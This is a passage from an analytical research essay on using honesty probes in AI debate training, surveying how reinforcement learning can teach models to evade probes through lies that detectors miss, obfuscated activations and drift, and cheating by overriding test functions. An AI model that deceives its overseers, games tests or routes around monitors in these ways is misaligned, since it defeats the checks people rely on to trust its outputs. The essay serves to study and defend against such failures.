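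They attribute that fall mainly to extremal failure, where optimisation pushes the model into situations in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. This is the main danger in the three-argument example. The probe's track record comes from a population in which one argument in a hundred is a missed lie, but at β = 0.1 nearly every argument is one. A real probe probably also stops tracking truth in some situations, given how poorly Goyal and colleagues' probes did on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

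Causal failure occurs when a developer acts on something that accompanies honesty without producing it. Suppose that honest speeches in the probe's training data usually quoted the story, so quotations raise the score. Teaching a debater to add quotations to the lies it already tells would then raise the score without making it more honest. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post by Garrabrant on which the 2018 paper builds, offers a test for causal failure, which disappears if one only picks high-scoring cases instead of intervening to raise their scores. By this test, causal failure doesn't occur when selecting among fixed arguments, but it becomes possible once training changes how the debater writes or the activations that the probe reads.

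Adversarial failure involves an agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In such cases, the regulator creates the troublesome goal by offering the reward. A debater rewarded for its probe score fits this description, even if it had no prior goal of deceiving the developer. A debater that knew about the probe and planned around it to pursue its own goals would be a more serious case. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models capable of them.

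*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category seems too broad to be very useful. Its author had also worried that the category is defined in terms of agents while the others are defined statistically, but has since mostly accepted this. The difference still matters in practice for a probe-based judge. Through selection, one debater might stumble on lies the probe misses, while another might look for them deliberately. Both could produce the same arguments with the same scores, so the developer could not tell from the scores which kind of debater training had produced.

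## Does training change the debater's words or its activations?

Training usually changes both the debater's words and its activations. The standard reinforcement-learning update pushes the debater towards speeches that earn a high reward, and its activations shift too because the same weights produce both. If the developer instead differentiates through the probe, so that the update includes the slope of the probe's score, training also pushes the activations directly towards a better score. The debater could then repeat a lie word for word and pass a probe that used to flag it.

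### Two terms in the gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the debater gives the speech y, and h(y) its activations while giving it. Both depend on the model's weights. The judge scores the speech and the probe scores the activations, so the reward r depends on y and on h(y). The expected reward is

E[r] = Σ π(y) × r(y, h(y))

summed over every speech the debater could give. Training needs the gradient of this sum, written ∇, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights to raise it fastest. Each entry in the sum is a product of two quantities that depend on the weights, so the product rule gives

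∇E[r] = Σ r × ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) × ∇r(y, h(y))

Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y), both sums are averages over the speeches the debater actually gives:

∇E[r] = E[r × ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r through h]

The first term changes what the debater says by making highly rewarded speeches more likely. The second keeps each speech fixed and changes how the model represents it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive the same two terms for a penalty on any unwanted concept.

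In the example of Bob's false speech about the cook, the first term shifts training towards whichever of the two wordings scored earlier has the higher reward. The second term changes the activations for a single wording. The lower-scoring wording had activations of (1, 1.5). The probe's weights are (2, −2), so its score rises if the first activation goes up and the second goes down. If training moved the activations to (1.5, 1), the probe's sum would rise from −1 to 1 and its score from 0.27 to 0.73. Bob's reward would rise from 0.73 to 0.97, though his words stayed the same.

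Policy-gradient methods keep only the first term. They compute the reward for each sampled speech, store it as a number, and differentiate only the log-probability of the speech. With an ordinary reward this loses nothing, because the reward depends only on the text and the second term is zero. With a probe that reads the debater's own activations, the second term is generally not zero and the algorithm simply leaves it out. (It really is zero if a frozen copy of the model reads the text for the probe, since the trained model then "cannot improve its reward by shifting the activations the probe reads", as *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) puts it.)

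A developer keeps the second term by putting the probe in the loss, the quantity that training reduces by following its slope. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, do this with a loss for each token of

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and a positive z means harmful or dishonest. The loss is positive until z falls to −1, and until then its slope tells training exactly which way to move the activations. A KL penalty offers little protection, since it stays at zero if the activations change but the probabilities of the words don't.

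### Why the activations move anyway

It would be convenient if dropping the second term left the activations alone. But a policy-gradient step changes the weights in order to make some speech more likely, and those weights also compute the activations for every other speech. To first order, a small step changes the probe's score on a fixed text by

change in score ≈ ∇score · (change in weights)

This is zero only if the step is perpendicular to the gradient of the score, which the algorithm does not ensure. The score could rise or fall. Fel and colleagues likewise warn that leaving the probe out of the differentiation "does not freeze the reader".

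The result is also weaker evidence than it seems if the debater writes private notes before it speaks. The notes are part of its output, so the policy gradient acts on them. Bob might give the same speech after two different sets of notes but have different activations each time, and training would favour whichever notes led to the better probe score. Someone who compared only the speeches would wrongly conclude that the activations had changed without any change in the words.

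Training can also reinforce evasion that first happens by chance. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) considers a system that stores its beliefs separately from its desires, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs and its output affects the reward, but the reward directly updates only the desires. Byrnes argued that no gradient would directly undermine the tool, then added a footnote on 13 February 2026 calling this oversimplified. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that the tool detects and one that it doesn't. If the system happens to carry out the second, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. A plan that only partly avoids detection might also earn some reward, and the system could then improve it step by step. Byrnes still thinks the separation helps, because the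 reward can't directly create an evasive plan that the system doesn't already have. Language models don't have that separation, so a debater has less protection against learning to evade the probe than the system he describes.

Developers can also select for certain activations without sending any gradient through the probe. Suppose one trains eight debaters with different random seeds and keeps the one that gets the best probe scores on a fixed set of speeches. The text is the same for all eight, so the choice depends entirely on their activations. Choosing one run out of eight is weak selection compared with thousands of training steps, but the effect accumulates if the developer also chooses the stopping point, the penalty and the learning rate this way. Fel and colleagues mention a similar indirect pressure, in which developers adjust rewards or settings after seeing a model misbehave.

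### Separating words, activations and drift

If the original probe passes more of a debater's lies after training, there are three possible explanations. Training may have produced obfuscated arguments, which are lies worded so that the probe passes them even when the untrained model reads them. It may have produced obfuscated activations, where the probe would still flag the lie if the untrained model read it, but no longer flags it from the trained model's activations. Or the cause may be representation drift, where training changes how the model encodes honesty as a side effect, and would have done so even without a probe in the reward.

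(Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation" because it suggests an intent to conceal. They prefer "circumvention", since a gradient can route around a probe without the model having any such intent.)

The developer can distinguish between the explanations by running the same text through different models. The numbers below are invented. In every row, the developer uses the original, frozen probe.

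| When the debater told the lies | Which model reads them | Lies flagged out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The untrained debater | 90 |
| After training | The untrained debater | 60 |
| After training | A control, trained with no probe in the reward | 50 |
| After training | The trained debater | 35 |

The first two rows use the same model and probe, so the fall from 90 to 60 comes from the words. The words stay the same in the remaining rows, so the further fall from 60 to 35 comes from the activations. The control model accounts for 10 of those 25 lost detections, so the developer can attribute the other 15 to having the probe in the reward. The control is essential because drift and the effect of the probe's reward can give identical readings on a single trained model.

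In practice the split would be less exact. Two controls trained with different seeds might differ by several detections, so the developer would need more than one control. The text run through each model has to include everything that came before the lie, such as the earlier speeches and any private notes. The developer should also run honest speeches through each model, since a probe can flag more lies simply by flagging more speeches of every kind.

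Refitting the probe on the trained model can also show whether the information is still there. If a refit probe separates lies from honest statements and the frozen one doesn't, the model still represents the difference, but the old weights or threshold no longer fit it. If the refit probe also fails, the model may have lost the information or may encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. Fel and colleagues found such an encoding in an image model that classified birds. After they removed the average difference between land and water backgrounds at one layer, a refit linear probe on that layer could barely tell the backgrounds apart (an AUROC of 0.59), but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within the next two layers.

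### When the gradient runs through the probe

The clearest comparison of the two routes so far comes from Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method, to train a 9-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle whose answer was in a file the model was told not to open. A probe detected the forbidden action from the activations, and its score was subtracted from the reward. One version treated the score as a fixed number, and another differentiated through it. In a third, the probe was applied to the activations of a separate frozen model as it processed the text.

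To check the original probe after training, they ran transcripts from the untrained model through each trained model, as in the test above. After 150 updates with gradients through the score, the probe's balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance. In the other versions, it was still between 0.87 and 0.90. A refit probe scored 0.97 or 0.98 on every model, so the models still represented the forbidden action clearly.

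In the version with the separate reader, the reward didn't depend on the trained model's activations, yet the original probe still lost about a tenth of its accuracy. This drift must have been a side effect of the model learning to behave differently.

A second experiment, on harmful answers from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, included a control with no harm penalty. The original probe's AUROC was 0.87 in the control and between 0.84 and 0.86 when the developers used the probe's score as a policy-gradient reward. When they instead backpropagated through the probe, the AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. For one of these models, it was 0.30 after 400 updates, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Newly trained linear probes still had an AUROC of at least 0.83. Each setting had only one run, so the gap of 0.01 to 0.03 between the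 control and the policy-gradient reward could easily be noise, but the drop from backpropagating through the probe is far too large to be noise.

Fel and colleagues also tested the effect of the direct gradient separately. They started with a loss that affected the model only through the text it was likely to produce, then added a term whose gradient passed through the original probe to the activations. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 on one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 on the other.

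Libon and colleagues also examined behaviour. When they trained models by differentiating through a frozen probe, the activations quickly crossed to the side the probe classifies as safe, while the models kept giving harmful answers. Other studies have also produced obfuscated activations. Findings differ on how much a probe penalty adds to the drift that ordinary training causes.

None of the experiments described here involved a debate, and the probes in Fel and colleagues' two experiments detected rule-breaking and harmfulness, not honesty. I am inferring that a truthfulness probe in a debater would behave the same way. But the mathematics of the two terms doesn't depend on what the probe detects, so I expect at least the ordering to carry over, with probes that training differentiates through failing faster than probes in a policy-gradient reward.

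### Drift with no probe in the reward

Drift alone can break a probe's threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on small logic puzzles, each with a list of facts, a list of rules and a goal. The model had to say whether the goal followed from the facts. If it didn't, the model could earn a reward by saying so and listing everything that did follow, and a program checked the list. But the model always got a smaller reward for claiming, without proof, that the goal followed, even when the goal didn't follow and the claim was a bluff.

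In one condition, the reward for an accepted list was only about 4% higher than the reward for a bluff, and the untrained model got its lists right 77% of the time. Bluffing therefore earned a higher reward on average. Models trained in this condition ended up claiming that every goal followed. The reward did not use a probe or the models' activations.

Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. It read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had begun to answer, and was 99% accurate. They applied it unchanged to the trained models and also fitted a new probe to each one. Ten of the runs that began from this model collapsed into bluffing, with these results:

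| Probe | Result across the ten collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| Refit, accuracy | 97.5% to 98.8% |
| Frozen with its original threshold, accuracy | 50.8% to 72.5% |
| Frozen, AUROC | 0.92 to 0.99 |

In the collapsed models, the frozen probe had low accuracy but a high AUROC because it scored most puzzles whose goal did not follow above 0, its threshold for classifying a puzzle as derivable, but almost always below puzzles whose goal did follow. Puzzles whose goal did not follow averaged between +2 and +13 in these models, compared with between −18 and −9 in models that stayed honest. Puzzles whose goal did follow averaged between +22 and +27 in the collapsed models. A threshold of about 17 would have fallen between the two averages in every collapsed run, but the developer would have needed labelled examples from the trained model to find it.

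The frozen probe's ranking degraded less than its threshold, as with one of the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie. This again favours a judge who compares two debaters, since the frozen probe would misorder a random pair only 1% to 8% of the time.

Unlike a lie detector, however, the probe read the question and not the answer, so it measured whether the model represented the truth about a puzzle rather than whether it was lying. It may also have partly picked up the answer the model was about to give. The untrained model was nearly always honest, so its answers nearly always matched the truth, and a probe fitted to it couldn't tell the two apart. The upward shift would then reflect the coming bluff, with the model's representation of the truth still intact. Bottman and Oblomkov don't test this explanation. They caution that they read only one token position,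 and the result comes from one small model on one synthetic task. The pattern was much the same on a harder version of the puzzles, where the original probe was 90% accurate.

Researchers sometimes measure drift by the angle between the original probe's direction and that of a probe refit after training. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), the cosine between the two after GRPO training averaged about 0.44 across the model's layers, an angle of about 64 degrees. None of the reported whole-network averages exceeded 0.9, and the cosine fell to 0.17 in the middle layers. The original probe may still work despite a change this large.

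In the two-number example, the honest average minus the dishonest average was (2, −2), and the probe's weights were the same. The gap between the two groups' average scores was 2 × 2 + (−2) × (−2) = 8. Suppose training changes the difference to (4, 0). This direction is 45 degrees from the old one, but the gap in the original probe's scores is still 2 × 4 + (−2) × 0 = 8. If the spread within each group hasn't changed, the original probe works as well as before. Fel and colleagues saw something similar in a real model, where the direction of harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. To find out whether a probe still works, a developer has to test it on labelled statements.

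### Are probes harder to evade than text monitors?

FAR.AI's Deception Team thinks typical reinforcement learning is more likely to change a model's outputs than its activations. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* acknowledges the worry that activations change easily under direct optimisation, but gives two reasons for the opposite view. First, internal representations are "load-bearing". A model that deceives strategically has to keep track of the truth it is hiding. Suppressing that representation tends to damage the model's abilities, and learning an entirely new one is difficult late in training. Second, typical training puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs.

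The second reason follows from the gradient if the developer uses a policy-gradient method, but it fails if the developer differentiates through the probe. Even with a policy gradient, it covers only one way of getting past a probe, because a debater can still find words that the probe passes.

A more basic objection to the load-bearing argument is that the model may depend on a representation without depending on the particular direction that the probe reads. Byrnes makes a version of this point in reply to a reader who suggested that useful knowledge would be hard to hide. He says that if a system learns to evade an interpretability tool, its model of the world is still accurate, but the tool can't detect it. The experiments with refit probes fit this description well. The information survived, as FAR.AI's team would predict, but the frozen probes did not stay accurate. The models also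 seemed to lose little ability when the original probe stopped working. On the number puzzle, the model trained with gradients through the probe learned to solve the task honestly about as well as the others.

Moving a representation may also be easier than the phrase "entirely new" implies. Fel and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear model in which a filter permanently removes the direction that carries an unwanted feature. The model immediately makes errors that correlate with the missing feature, and these errors drive an update that writes the feature back along a direction the next layer already reads. In their simulation, the correlation between the feature and one of the values passed to the next layer rose from 0.02 to 0.61. The model only has to re-encode the feature, which is still in its input. But this is a toy model whose errors act directly on the representation, and its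 constraint is extreme, equivalent to a very strong penalty on one direction. The result shows that re-encoding can be easy, but not that a policy gradient would often cause it.

The case against text monitors is also incomplete. FAR.AI's team built a model that solves a programming problem by hardcoding the expected answer to its one test, then offers a dubious justification. A small monitor, Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, accepted the solution even after a warning to look out for this trick. That result is worrying for debate, where the judge is much the same kind of text monitor, but the demonstration didn't include a probe facing the same pressure. The team also says the robustness of text monitors is an open question, because some recent work finds that models struggle to hide their reasoning on difficult tasks.

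For a debater trained with a policy gradient, the evidence supports FAR.AI's view of the activations but not its broader conclusion about probes. Bob has to know which lines of the story incriminate the navigator in order to steer the judge away from them, so his model will probably keep representing the truth, and including a probe in the reward may add only a little to the drift in its activations. The greater danger is that he finds wording that the probe scores as truthful when it isn't.

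Refitting gives probes one advantage over text monitors. If the evidence of a lie disappears from the speeches, retraining can't help a judge that reads only the speeches, whereas refitting a probe recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in the language-model experiments above. But refitting needs labelled statements. Speeches from before training already have labels, and the developer can run them through the new model with little compute, but they won't contain the kinds of lie the debater has learned since.

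## What happened when models were trained with probes or lie detectors in the loop?

Some models became more honest, and others learned to lie in ways the detector missed. In the most thorough experiment so far, Cundy and Gleave found that small changes to a single training recipe were enough to produce either outcome. Their models lied in under 10% to over 90% of responses, depending on the detector's accuracy, the training algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty. Experiments on cheating, invented facts and toxic language have also had mixed results, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model had a good alternative to misbehaving.

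### A lie detector in the labelling

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt containing several facts, a user's question about at least one of them, and two responses, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful response describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and adds that usage is up 12%. A response counts as deceptive only if it contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the model always has the information it needs to answer honestly.

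They used 5% of the examples, about 3,250, to train a logistic-regression probe on activations from the model's middle layer at the last token of each response. The probe's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. Catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful responses. Every flagged response goes to an expensive labeller, so developers have a reason to keep false alarms rare.

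The simulated labels for the remaining examples came from the rewards given earlier (2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth, −1 for a caught lie). The chance that a labeller prefers the lie is

exp(lie's reward) / (exp(lie's reward) + exp(truth's reward))

This gives a 73% chance that labellers prefer the lie if the detector misses it, and 12% if the detector catches it. Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the caught lie, which doesn't follow from their stated rewards. If they used those rewards, labellers would have preferred the lie in about one pair in eight even with a perfect detector. The slip doesn't affect the deception rates they report, because they measured those on the trained models' own responses.

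They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses and then trained it further with one of two algorithms. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the labelled pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It is off-policy, so the model learns from text it didn't generate during training. GRPO is on-policy. Here, the model generates eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them.

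### When the models switched to lying

GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, judged whether the trained models' responses were deceptive. Three of the models based on Llama 3.1 8B show the range of outcomes:

| Algorithm | True positive rate of the detector | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its responses, often because the system prompt said that outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie. Two of the three trained models therefore lied less often than the original.

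As the detector became less accurate, the deception rate under DPO rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates, while the rate under GRPO jumped to over 85%. Cundy and Gleave place the jump at a true positive rate of somewhere between 60% and 75%, depending partly on the reward model.

The jump came surprisingly early. Suppose that the reward model could tell lies from truth but couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss. It would favour lying only if labellers preferred the lie in more than half of all pairs:

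0.12 × TPR + 0.73 × (1 − TPR) > 0.5

where TPR is the true positive rate. This requires a TPR below about 38%. The GRPO models switched to lying well above that, when a randomly chosen lie was still a bad bet, so they had probably learned to tell the kind of lie that gets through. Their responses did evade the training detector almost every time.

DPO gives the model much less opportunity to learn this, because the model trains on only one pair of responses per question and gets no scores for its own attempts. With the 82% detector, a model that merely copied the labellers' overall preferences would lie about 23% of the time, and the DPO model lied 15% of the time. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO may be largely unable to tailor responses to the detector. However, GRPO also uses a separate reward model and DPO doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

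The KL penalty (β) mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate was about 68% and β was below 0.05, around 90% of GRPO's responses were lies that the detector missed. Raising β brought the deception rate down towards zero. When the true positive rate was about 91%, changing β made much less difference. At β = 0.001 the model settled on a template, starting every answer with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and then giving a vague approximation. A human reader would soon notice the template, but at the default β of 0.1 the responses were varied and fluent.

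### How the lies got past the detector

During evaluation, the detector read the original model's activations, even when the trained model had written the response. The evasion that Cundy and Gleave measured must therefore come from the text of the responses. In a debate, this would take the form of obfuscated arguments. The result doesn't show whether training also produced obfuscated activations. Their detector depended partly on phrasing, and they found that adversarial wording could fool it.

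Many of the lies from the 93% model scored just under the detector's threshold and well above honest responses. A lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms. In this experiment, once a lie was under the threshold, lowering its score further did not increase the reward. A probe-based judge that adds the raw score to the reward would keep rewarding every improvement in the score. This suggests that its debaters might end up telling lies that no threshold could separate from the truth.

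Some of the honesty at high true positive rates seems to have come from the reward model's failure to identify lies that the detector had missed. Cundy and Gleave tried a second reward model, trained on the exact rewards, so that its training data showed which lies the detector had missed. GRPO models then stayed deceptive up to a true positive rate of about 75%, instead of about 60% with the ordinary reward model. Even the second reward model identified only about 35% of missed lies when the detector caught 88% of all lies, because its training data contained so few missed lies. I infer that putting a probe's score directly into a debater's reward would remove this accidental protection. Each missed lie would receive its full reward the first time the debater told it, so a debater might need a better detector to stay honest than these models did.

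False alarms can also do harm. In one variant, Cundy and Gleave skipped the careful labeller and gave −1 to every flagged response, including truthful ones, which is closer to what a probe-based judge would do. Results were similar for true positive rates between 50% and 90%, but above 90%, where false alarms became common, deception rose again. Cundy and Gleave describe these results as preliminary, and much of the rise may come from a single run at 95%.

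Model size made no clear difference between 1 and 8 billion parameters. All the models had low deception rates when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

### Penalising a programmer for cheating

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, lying always earned the highest available reward. *Steering RL Training* (2025) studied a task where an honest solution, if the model could find one, could earn as much as a dishonest one. The team gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, difficult programming problems and told it the name of the function that would test its code. The model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Without intervention, it learned to do this in every run, usually within about 100 training steps, and the trained models cheated on 79% of evaluation problems.

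The team then trained a linear probe on examples of this kind of cheating and subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution whenever the probe fired. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet the model didn't learn to cheat in any of the three runs. A simulated monitor that used the true labels with 10% flipped at random did worse. The model learned to cheat in one of the three runs with that monitor, and the average cheating rate was 15%.

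The team suggests that the probe may have picked up precursors of cheating. But the two monitors' results differed by only one run, which is too little to rank them. A few runs also showed signs of evasion. Where models learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one such run with a probe, the model's code contained more superfluous comments and misleading explanations by the end.

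*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the same task with ten runs per setting and found the opposite ranking. Most runs with a probe penalty learned to cheat, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than the untrained one. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy limited cheating at least as well as probes that were equally or more accurate before training. A probe's errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, while the simulated monitors make errors at random. The probe's accuracy before training doesn't measure how easily a model can find that pattern.

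The probes' training data probably explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Wong and colleagues' main probe was trained on other datasets, which had no examples of this cheat. They also trained a probe on cheating solutions from three earlier runs, as the 2025 team had done with its own examples. That probe suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in new ones. This is a problem for a truthfulness probe, because a developer can't collect examples of lies that the debater hasn't yet invented.

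In Wong and colleagues' runs with the probe penalty, the model first found cheating solutions that the probe missed even when applied to the original model's activations. The activations themselves shifted only after cheating had become dominant. The probe then scored the same text about 0.24 lower on the trained model than on the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

That shift is evidence that a policy gradient can add substantially to ordinary drift. When the team discarded flagged solutions instead of penalising them, some runs still learned to cheat but the activations didn't shift, so cheating alone doesn't explain the change. The penalty probably caused it. Fel and colleagues saw much less damage from a policy-gradient penalty on their number puzzle, perhaps because their model learned to solve it honestly, which left the probe little to flag.

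Small or infrequent penalties did not stop models from cheating, and the models had no need to evade the probe. But when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution, scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers, with activations that the probe scored well.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The most encouraging result comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026), which trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to retract or correct facts it had invented in long answers. Probes located factual claims and estimated whether each was false. When a claim looked doubtful, the developers opened a separate exchange in which the model could keep, retract or correct it. Another probe scored the retraction or correction, and the reward was this score multiplied by the original model's ratings for legibility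 and for staying on topic. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model.

The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but training against a probe doesn't account for most of that reduction. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing accounted for 35 of the 58 percentage points, because the model then made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves contributed another 13 points. Without help from the probes, the trained model's answers contained 10% fewer hallucinations than the original model's. An untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections produced about 31% fewer.

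Still, the training seems to have improved the corrections. Successful retractions and corrections became more common during training, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The model's answers contained about as many checkable claims as before (63.4 on average, against 63.6), so it didn't improve by becoming vague. In a test on one training run, the reward probes identified good corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's. One weakness is that Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If it consistently accepted some kind of false correction, the probe could learn to reward it and the evaluation would miss it. The team checked samples by hand to guard against this.

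Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe, though they say more optimisation might change this. The task makes honesty unusually easy, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can always retract the claim, and it gets no reward for defending a falsehood.

In a biography-writing task from Wong and colleagues, the reward encouraged hallucination. It included points for the number of facts, and the model learned to pad its biographies with invented ones because the extra detail gained more reward than the errors lost. Adding a penalty from a hallucination probe didn't reduce this. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training. Hallucination fell slightly after several improvements to the set-up. The model and the probe were also different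 from Goodfire's, so the incentive may not be the only reason the results differed.

### Probes and toxic language

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared an indirect way of training a model with a probe to a direct one. They used a version of Gemma 3 1B with no safety training and had it reply to toxic internet comments. In the indirect method, the model wrote five replies to each comment before fine-tuning. The researchers used a linear probe to pick the least toxic reply as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. When they used a text classifier to pick the pairs instead, the rate fell to 11%.

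The probe remained accurate after this training, with an AUROC of 0.977. Two held-out probes averaged 0.938, compared with 0.866 for held-out probes after training on the classifier's pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to preserve the distinction the probe detects, because the model has to tell preferred replies from rejected ones.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. It comes from one run of each version, with toxicity measured on 100 prompts, so the gap between 14% and 11% is three replies. Refit probes did even worse than the held-out ones after classifier-based training (0.770), which is odd if the only problem was that the representation had moved. The same classifier both selected that model's training pairs and labeled its replies as toxic or not, which may have distorted the comparison.

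In the direct version, the model learned to predict toxic comments while the loss included the probe's score, so gradients passed through the probe. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the probe penalty. The original probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty. The probe was damaged much less than when Fel and colleagues differentiated through a probe, but the penalty also barely reduced toxicity.

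### Four differences between the experiments

The experiments differ in whether the model could do well without misbehaving, how much it explored, how the probe was used in training, and what the researchers held out of training to check the result.

| Experiment | Could good behaviour pay? | Exploration | Role of the probe | Independent check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Yes, but missed lies paid more | High | Labels for a reward model | GPT-4o | Mostly honest or mostly deceptive |
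| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | Yes, but missed lies paid more | None | Labels for pairs | GPT-4o | Under 25% deceptive |
| *Steering RL Training* | Yes, if the model could solve the problem | High | Penalty | Real tests | No cheating in three runs |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | Yes, if the model could solve the problem | High | Penalty | Real tests | Cheating in most of ten runs |
| Prasad and colleagues | Yes, by retracting | High | Reward, read from a frozen model | Gemini with web search | Better corrections |
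| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | Yes | Low | Choice of pairs | Text classifier, held-out probes | Less toxicity |
| Wehner and Fritz, direct | No, the training text was toxic | None | Term in the loss | Text classifier, held-out probes | Almost no benefit |

No single column explains the outcomes. High exploration and a probe that directly affects the reward each appear with both the best and the worst results. The experiments also used different models and probes, so comparing rows can only suggest causes. Comparisons within one experiment are better evidence. They support the view that exploration matters (Cundy and Gleave's two algorithms) and that it matters whether the model has a good alternative to misbehaving.

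Wong and colleagues tested the value of an alternative by adding easier programming problems. All the runs without a monitor learned to cheat on the hard set, but only 60% did on the easy one. Their rewards help to explain why. Code that ran earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flagged solution lost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With these rewards, cheating pays better whenever

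monitor accuracy < 1 − (honest success rate / 2)

To make honesty worthwhile, the monitor has to be right at least 82.5% of the time at a 35% success rate, but only 60% of the time at an 80% success rate. The formula is a rough guide, because it leaves out how hard the cheat is to discover and assumes that the monitor's errors are random. A probe with predictable errors would need to be more accurate.

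Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't by itself make it an independent check. Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, then tested three others on the results. The training judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and that of the other three by 30% to 34%. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes degraded less, but after much weaker optimisation.

### Where an assigned debater would fall

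None of these experiments involved a debate, so placing a debater in the table is an inference. A debater assigned a false answer, such as Bob, would belong in a row that no experiment has tested, because he has no honest way to win, he explores widely if a policy gradient trains him on his own speeches, and the probe's score is part of his reward.

That combination is worrying because, by the formula above, a model with an honest success rate of zero gains by lying to any monitor that makes mistakes. The models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment always had a truthful answer with a reward of 1, and the GRPO models still turned to lying when the detector missed too many lies. Bob's only honest option is to concede, which benefits him only if the probe's score is weighted heavily. Wong and colleagues' collapsed runs suggest that a heavy weight can also teach a model to satisfy the probe and stop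 doing the task.

The KL penalty would probably protect Bob less than it protected Cundy and Gleave's models. They penalised their models for moving away from a mostly honest reference model. Bob's reference model is instructed to argue that the cook did it, so staying close to that model means continuing to argue for a falsehood. The penalty could still discourage the kind of strange wording that appeared at very low β.

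Alice is in a much better position because she has the correct answer and can win both the verdict and a good probe score by arguing honestly. This makes her situation closer to that of Prasad and colleagues' model. Bob can also argue honestly if the developer lets both debaters choose their answers. If the developer instead assigns sides and trains one model for both roles, the model would have Alice's incentives in half its debates and Bob's in the other half, and no experiment here shows which would prevail.

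The check column would be the hardest to fill in for debate. Every team in the table could check what the model should have done, such as by running the tests or searching the web. Developers can also check debates about questions with known answers, but they want to use debate for questions they can't check this way.

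## Does the opposing debater reduce the pressure on the probe or add to it?

The opposing debater can reduce the pressure on the probe or add to it. If it can refute lies in text, it reduces the pressure, because a lie that gets past the probe can still lose the debate. If the judge compares the two debaters' probe scores, the opponent adds pressure, because each debater gains by outscoring the other, however high both scores already are. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Experiments on debaters trained on text alone suggest that an opponent prevents some manipulation of the judge but also learns to manipulate the judge.

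### Scoring the debaters against each other

In the debate about the ship's radio, a developer can make the reward zero-sum by giving each debater the difference between its own total and its opponent's:

reward = own verdict − opponent's verdict + weight × (own probe score − opponent's probe score)

With a weight of 0.5 on the probe score, Alice's honest case gets a reward of −0.20 + 0.23 = 0.03, and Bob's false case gets −0.03. If both raise their probe scores by 0.1, their rewards don't change. If only Bob raises his, he gains 0.05 and Alice loses 0.05, so each debater has an incentive to keep raising their score.

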